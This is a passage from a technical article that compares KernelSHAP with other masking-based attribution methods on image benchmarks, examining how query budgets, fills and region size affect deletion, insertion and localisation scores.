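A more practical approach is to compute a separate KernelSHAP map for each fill and test every map with every fill, as in the table for the tern. Running occlusion with the same fills would show how much of any advantage comes from the matching fill alone. A user who needs a single map can average the values from several fills, which by additivity gives the Shapley values of the averaged game. For the tern, the averages are 1 for the cap, 1.2 for the wing and 0.25 for the water. The resulting ranking (wing, cap, water) scores 1.72 with black and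 1.80 with blur. It isn't the best ranking in either test, but its mean score of 1.76 is better than the 2.01 and 1.83 of the two single-fill rankings. Averaging over two fills takes twice as many queries, or half as many coalitions for the same number of queries.

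## How KernelSHAP compares with other methods on images

In the largest recent comparison that includes KernelSHAP, it ranked ninth of 13 masking methods on deletion with one standard network and tenth with another. Danese and colleagues published this comparison along with WaFR, their own masking method for very large images. Results in older comparisons, from 2021 to 2024, vary. KernelSHAP has the best deletion score in one and ranks sixth of eight in another.

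KernelSHAP may score poorly on the deletion test because it had too few queries, its regions were too coarse, or its masking baseline differed from the test's. The best deletion order may also differ from the Shapley order, in which case better estimates wouldn't help.

### Fifty superpixels on ImageNet

Danese and colleagues gave KernelSHAP 50 superpixels and 1,002 queries per image. They ran the usual deletion and insertion tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing 1% of the pixels at each step. The competing methods included PartitionSHAP and Sobol. PartitionSHAP, part of the SHAP package, repeatedly splits the image in two and computes a variant of Shapley values for the pieces. Sobol masks the squares of an 11-by-11 grid and measures how much of the variation in the score each square accounts for. They also included two controls that ignore the classifier, a random map and a map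 that ranks pixels by how close they are to the centre.

| Map | Queries | ResNet-50: deletion | ResNet-50: insertion | VGG16: deletion | VGG16: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartitionSHAP | 5,000 | **0.066** | **0.734** | 0.051 | **0.659** |
| WaFR | 1,024 | 0.069 | 0.717 | **0.049** | 0.640 |
| Sobol | 3,936 | 0.111 | 0.667 | 0.097 | 0.582 |
| KernelSHAP | 1,002 | 0.142 | 0.645 | 0.117 | 0.557 |
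| Random | 0 | 0.152 | 0.352 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| Centre | 0 | 0.194 | 0.576 | 0.169 | 0.507 |

On VGG16, the random map beat KernelSHAP on deletion, but KernelSHAP's insertion score was more than twice as high, which suggests that it did find relevant areas. The centre map also did worse than the random map on deletion with both networks, but far better on insertion. The shape of the masked area is probably the reason. The random map appears to give every pixel its own random value, so it masks small spots all over the picture, while KernelSHAP and the centre map remove compact areas. A better control for KernelSHAP would mask the same 50 superpixels in random order.

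The number of queries can't explain the whole gap. PartitionSHAP used five times as many as KernelSHAP, but WaFR used almost the same number as KernelSHAP and got half its deletion score. At this image size, WaFR fits a regression to 256 small squares, so finer regions probably helped. Its regression also has a penalty that shrinks small coefficients to zero, which limits noise when there are only four queries per square. Without this sparse regression, WaFR's deletion score with ResNet-50 rose from 0.069 to 0.117.

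Danese and colleagues don't state KernelSHAP's masking baseline, so we can't tell whether it matched the deletion test's. But a mismatch was probably not the main problem. When they changed WaFR's own fill from local average colours to plain grey, its deletion scores worsened by only 0.005 and 0.006, compared with KernelSHAP's gap of about 0.07. SHAP's default limit of ten regions could matter more, because if it was active, 40 of the 50 superpixels were tied at zero.

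A map could score poorly on deletion and still be well placed. On DeiT, a vision transformer, KernelSHAP's deletion score of 0.329 was hardly better than the centre map's 0.335. But its highest-ranked pixel lay on the object in 81% of the test images, narrowly the best result of all the masking methods.

### Small defects in large images

The same study includes photographs of industrial defects from the VisA and Real-IAD collections, and sections of tissue scans with tumours. The evidence in these images can be tiny, so the deletion test uses steps that grow exponentially, from 1/262,144 of the image to all of it. It sets the masked pixels to grey and rescales the scores so that the intact image scores 1 and the fully masked image scores 0.

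People have marked the defects and tumours, so the maps can also be scored on how well they locate them. The table uses the AUROC, which measures how reliably a map ranks pixels inside the marked area above those nearby. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect map scores 1. The last row comes from a different test, which arranges four ImageNet photographs in a 2-by-2 grid and measures the share of positive attribution that falls on the photograph of the explained class. Chance in this test is 0.25.

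| Test | KernelSHAP | Random | Sobol | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisA: deletion (lower is better) | 0.953 | 0.956 | **0.736** | 0.794 |
| Tissue: deletion (lower is better) | 0.837 | 0.899 | 0.896 | **0.750** |
| VisA: localisation | 0.691 | 0.500 | **0.886** | 0.825 |
| Real-IAD: localisation | 0.839 | 0.500 | **0.917** | 0.874 |
| Tissue: localisation | 0.662 | 0.500 | **0.752** | 0.697 |
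| Photograph grid: share on the right photograph | **0.846** | 0.250 | 0.686 | 0.748 |

(PartitionSHAP could not run on the largest images, so its averages cover fewer sizes.)

KernelSHAP scored 0.953 on VisA, practically the same as the random map's 0.956. Much of the similarity comes from the deletion test giving equal weight to every doubling of the masked area. With 50 equal superpixels, each covers 2% of the image, so more than two thirds of the curve comes before the first superpixel is fully masked. That part of the curve depends on the order in which pixels within a superpixel are masked, and KernelSHAP doesn't rank those pixels.

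The average is also fragile because it weights eight image sizes equally, however many images each has. For images 960 pixels wide, KernelSHAP scored 1.701, with a confidence interval of ±0.986. A score above 1 means that masking tended to raise the defect score. At the other seven sizes, KernelSHAP scored between 0.433 and 0.965, and its average without the 960-pixel images would be 0.847. Occlusion also scored above 1.5 at 960 pixels, so the random map may have done badly there too, and dropping those images would not necessarily put KernelSHAP ahead.

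Coarse regions hurt localisation. On Real-IAD, the share of KernelSHAP's positive attribution inside the box around the defect fell from 0.520 for images 512 pixels wide to 0.306 at 1,024 and 0.091 at 2,048. The larger images show more of the surroundings, but KernelSHAP still divided them into only 50 superpixels. For WaFR, which keeps dividing the regions that matter, the share averaged 0.895 over all sizes. KernelSHAP's deletion scores at the same three sizes were 0.873, 0.840 and 0.870, so they did not reveal how much less precise the maps had become.

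Increasing the number of queries from 512 to 2,048 barely changed KernelSHAP's localisation scores on 2,048-pixel images from Real-IAD and the tissue scans. The deletion scores in the MorphoSHAP budget sweep were similarly flat. Using WaFR's fill in KernelSHAP raised its AUROC by 0.104 on VisA, but by no more than 0.004 on the other two collections.

KernelSHAP's best result was on the photograph grid, where the regions only had to be smaller than a whole photograph. It came second to WaFR, which scored 0.905. RISE scored 0.280, although it beat KernelSHAP on both deletion and insertion with ResNet-50. The test penalizes RISE because it averages class probabilities and so gives positive values to nearly everything. Its ranking may be much better than its score.

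### Two older tables that disagree

*Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023), the comparison that KernelSHAP won on deletion, used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs, which are only 32 pixels wide. It divided each image into 256 squares of 2 by 2 pixels. KernelSHAP and the deletion test both masked these squares with zeros, but the insertion test started from a blurred image, so KernelSHAP's masking matched only the deletion test.

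The table also includes KernelSHAP-S, which queries a surrogate instead of the classifier. The surrogate is a second network trained to reproduce the classifier's outputs from partly masked images. FastSHAP and the paper's own method, SimSHAP, both train a network to predict Shapley values directly.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | **−0.443** | 0.430 |
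| KernelSHAP-S | −0.305 | 0.542 |
| SimSHAP | −0.302 | **0.757** |
| SmoothGrad | −0.246 | 0.318 |
| FastSHAP | −0.133 | 0.748 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.075 | 0.563 |

The intact image scores 1 and the blank one scores 0, so a negative deletion score means that many partly masked images scored below the blank one. This can happen for a good reason, if the last visible regions count against the class, or because scattered black squares confuse the classifier.

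Matched masking fits the results well. Switching from the classifier to the surrogate removed the match and made KernelSHAP's deletion score worse by 0.138, while its insertion score improved by 0.112. But the scatter of masked squares also fits the results. The paper describes KernelSHAP's maps as somewhat chaotic, and SmoothGrad beat FastSHAP and Grad-CAM on deletion even though it struggled to find the main object. The table doesn't include a random order, which could distinguish between the two explanations. KernelSHAP's score also had a standard deviation of 0.157, larger than its lead.

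Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found nearly the opposite in *FastSHAP*. They used ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a 14-by-14 grid of regions. They ran KernelSHAP with SHAP's default settings, which means 2,440 queries for 196 regions. To score the maps, they trained another network on images with missing regions and measured how often it still agreed with the original classifier. They call their version of deletion "exclusion" and their version of insertion "inclusion".

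| Map | CIFAR-10: exclusion | CIFAR-10: inclusion | Imagenette: exclusion | Imagenette: inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | **0.42** | 0.78 | **0.51** | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| KernelSHAP-S | 0.54 | **0.86** | 0.61 | **0.82** |
| KernelSHAP | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Here KernelSHAP was the method that did not match the test, because it masked with zeros and queried the original classifier, while the test used a network trained to handle missing regions. KernelSHAP-S, whose masking was closer to the test's, scored 0.05 to 0.10 better in all four columns.

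KernelSHAP-S still does much worse than FastSHAP on exclusion. Both methods estimate the Shapley values of the same game, and FastSHAP even trains its network on KernelSHAP's regression loss, so a difference between objectives can't explain the gap. At least one of them must have had large estimation errors, probably KernelSHAP-S, which used only about 12 queries per region. Yet KernelSHAP-S's maps, which looked noisy, beat FastSHAP's on inclusion.

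FastSHAP's estimates have errors too. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) built image classifiers that produce their own Shapley values, and found these values more accurate on CIFAR-10 than FastSHAP's estimates for the same classifiers.

### Better estimates of 196 values

Accurate Shapley values can do well on both tests with this many regions. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) trained a FastSHAP-style network for transformers that divide an image into 196 patches. They removed patches by attention masking, and first fine-tuned the classifier to handle missing patches. Their method, ViT Shapley, used the same fine-tuned classifier as the tests, so both removed patches in the same way.

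| Map | Imagenette: deletion | Imagenette: insertion | Bone X-rays: deletion | Bone X-rays: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | **0.691** | **0.985** | **0.307** | **0.971** |
| RISE | 0.860 | 0.977 | 0.573 | 0.957 |
| Masking one patch at a time | 0.917 | 0.969 | 0.694 | 0.926 |
| Random | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.847 | 0.849 |

KernelSHAP is missing from this comparison. Covert, Kim and Lee found that it needed over 100,000 queries per image to converge, and that ViT Shapley was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 120,000 queries. SHAP's default number of queries for 196 regions is 49 times smaller than 120,000. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, KernelSHAP's error would be roughly seven times as large with the default number as with 120,000. Too few queries are therefore a likely cause of its weak exclusion scores in the FastSHAP comparison,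 although those scores came from a different network.

Matched masking does not account for all of ViT Shapley's lead, because it also came first when a separately trained network scored the masked images. However, it did worse than several other methods when the researchers retrained a classifier on images without the top-ranked patches. They attribute this to the position and shape of the gaps, which can reveal what was removed. When they retrained without giving the network each patch's position, ViT Shapley led again when few patches were deleted.

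The random rows also show why deletion scores from different papers aren't comparable. A random order scored 0.951 on the fine-tuned transformer and 0.090 on VGG16, because the transformer kept recognising objects with many patches missing, whereas VGG16 failed as soon as random pixels were removed.

### Faces and birds

KernelSHAP also performed worse than much simpler methods in *Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The comparison used 2,000 face photographs from each of Celeb-A and VGG-Face2, and 600 photographs of birds. HSIC is a masking method that measures the statistical dependence between each region's visibility and the class score.

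| Map | Celeb-A: deletion | VGG-Face2: deletion | Birds: deletion | Celeb-A: insertion | VGG-Face2: insertion | Birds: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC | **0.115** | **0.132** | **0.065** | 0.569 | **0.669** | 0.684 |
| RISE | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.067 | **0.570** | 0.653 | **0.719** |
| Plain gradient | 0.145 | 0.191 | 0.068 | 0.463 | 0.561 | 0.659 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.141 | 0.212 | 0.102 | 0.525 | 0.613 | 0.676 |
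| LIME | 0.148 | 0.203 | 0.107 | 0.525 | 0.619 | 0.681 |

On VGG-Face2 and the bird images, KernelSHAP had a worse deletion score than HSIC, RISE and the plain gradient. On Celeb-A, it scored slightly better than RISE and the gradient. It beat the gradient on insertion in all three collections, which again suggests that scattered pixels do unusually well on deletion. LIME's results were very close to KernelSHAP's throughout. Both methods fit a linear model to masked copies of the image, so the Shapley kernel probably made little difference.

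Chen and colleagues then used each map as the starting point for a search. They grouped patches of similar rank and reordered the groups, one at a time, using a score that combines four measures of how the network responds to them. Starting from KernelSHAP's map, this improved deletion on VGG-Face2 from 0.212 to 0.167 and insertion from 0.613 to 0.631. The groups came from KernelSHAP's ranking, so there was a better way to order them than the one KernelSHAP gave. But the search used extra queries, and it may have corrected sampling errors or found an order that exact Shapley values would also miss.

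Region size also had a clear effect. When the search started from a plain grid instead of a map, going from 49 to 196 patches improved the birds' deletion score from 0.106 to 0.085 but lowered their insertion score from 0.690 to 0.581. The change in deletion is more than half the gap between KernelSHAP and RISE.

### Separating the causes with 16 regions

None of these comparisons shows how the exact Shapley order or the best possible order would have scored. With up to 16 regions, one can compute both. There are 65,536 coalitions, which take about a minute at a thousand queries a second. After storing their scores, one never needs to run the classifier again:

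1. Calculate the exact Shapley values from the stored scores.
2. Run KernelSHAP many times at each budget of interest, looking up the scores it asks for.
3. Find the best deletion order with the same search as for the collision data. If $C(S)$ is the lowest possible total of the scores still to come after coalition $S$, then $C(\varnothing)=0$ and
$$C(S)=\min_{i\in S}\bigl(v(S\setminus\{i\})+C(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr).$$
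The region chosen at each coalition is the next one to mask.
4. Add up the class scores along the deletion path for each order.

Writing $\text{Del}$ for this sum, KernelSHAP's shortfall splits into two parts:

$$\text{Del}_{\text{KernelSHAP}}-\text{Del}_{\text{best}}=\underbrace{\text{Del}_{\text{KernelSHAP}}-\text{Del}_{\text{Shapley}}}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{\text{Del}_{\text{Shapley}}-\text{Del}_{\text{best}}}_{\text{different objectives}}.$$

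Only the first part can be negative. For example, suppose KernelSHAP queries only the blank image, the intact image, the face alone and the water alone in the two seabird games, which have the same Shapley values. Its estimates for face, wing and water are then 3, 0.5 and 1 in the original game and 3, −1 and 2.5 in the changed one, so it ranks them face, water, wing in both.

| Deletion sum | KernelSHAP | Exact Shapley order | Best order | Average random order |
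|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Changed game | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 6.5 |

KernelSHAP's sum is 5 in both games. In the original game, its shortfall is entirely estimation error, which more queries would remove. In the changed game, the estimation error happens to improve the score, which hides the difference between the objectives, and more queries would make the score *worse*. Step 2 therefore repeats KernelSHAP many times to average out chance errors.

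The average for a random order can be computed from the same stored scores by adding up the mean scores of the coalitions of each size. In the original game, the best order improves on this average by 1.5 and KernelSHAP's order by only 0.5, so KernelSHAP misses two thirds of the possible gain.

Measuring the effect of a mismatched baseline requires a second set of 65,536 queries with another fill. One then ranks the regions by their exact Shapley values under the first fill and tests that ranking with the second fill. In the tern example, a smaller version of this test, the baseline accounted for the entire gap to the best order.

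Testing the effect of coarser regions requires no new queries if the 16 regions form a 4-by-4 grid. Merging the squares into four blocks gives a smaller game whose scores are already stored. One can rank the blocks by Shapley value, mask them in that order with the squares inside each block in random order, and compare the resulting deletion curve with the one from ranking all 16 squares individually. Both curves have 16 steps, so the comparison doesn't give the coarse map an advantage for having fewer regions.

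Results with 16 regions don't show how large KernelSHAP's sampling error is with 50 or 196. For these larger numbers, one can increase the number of samples until KernelSHAP's deletion score stops changing, then search for a deletion order that scores better. If the search finds one, the improvement is a minimum estimate of the difference between KernelSHAP's objective and the deletion test's.

### What a fair comparison reports

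A deletion score alone shows only that masking in one order lowered the classifier's output faster than masking in another, for the images, classifier, output and fill tested. If the order also beats random orders of the same regions, it contains information about the masking game. The score doesn't show that the Shapley estimates are accurate, that the map is precise, or that the method would still do better with a different fill.

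Comparisons should give every method the same query budget or show each method at several budgets. In the WaFR study, the budgets for the same ImageNet photograph ranged from 50 queries for occlusion to 19,306 for MoXI. Trained explainers are harder to compare this way because most of their computation happens before the first explanation. FastSHAP took 146 minutes to train on Imagenette and then explained 1,000 images in about two seconds, whereas KernelSHAP took 18 hours for the same images. With training included, FastSHAP is much faster for 1,000 images, but not for one. Papers should also report the number of regions, the SHAP version, and whether feature selection was on.

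The deletion test should use several masking baselines, including at least one that none of the explainers used. With ResNet-50, PartitionSHAP narrowly beat WaFR on ordinary deletion, scoring 0.066 against 0.069 (lower is better). WaFR did better on ROAD, a test that fills masked pixels with noisy interpolations from their neighbours, scoring 0.139 against 0.148. Neither method uses that fill to build its maps. If a method wins with only one fill, the paper should report that.

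Deletion and insertion scores should be reported together, ideally with the same fills for both. *FW-Shapley* (2025) evaluates its image maps by inclusion alone. By inclusion, KernelSHAP-S was the best method in the FastSHAP comparison, but by exclusion it came third on CIFAR-10 and fourth on Imagenette. *BONES* (2024), a software library for comparing trained Shapley estimators, plots both curves. Methods that train on these scores, such as AHA and Ra-NEM, should also be evaluated with a test they were not trained for.

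Finally, some of the images should contain evidence whose location is known. Danese and colleagues built scenes in which a network has to detect one patterned square, and kept only those where it answered correctly both with and without the square. On 512-pixel scenes, with about 175 queries for each method, WaFR's highest-ranked pixel fell on the square 99.6% of the time and KernelSHAP's 16.5%. All the pixels in KernelSHAP's top superpixel tie for first place, and that superpixel can be much larger than the square, so coarse regions alone would lower its hit rate considerably.

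They also made scenes with two or four copies of the target, where any one copy is enough. WaFR, occlusion, RISE and another masking method, h-Shap, found only 29% to 70% of these redundant copies. The test did not include KernelSHAP. Exact Shapley values would give identical copies equal credit, so such scenes could show an advantage of KernelSHAP that a deletion score might not reflect.
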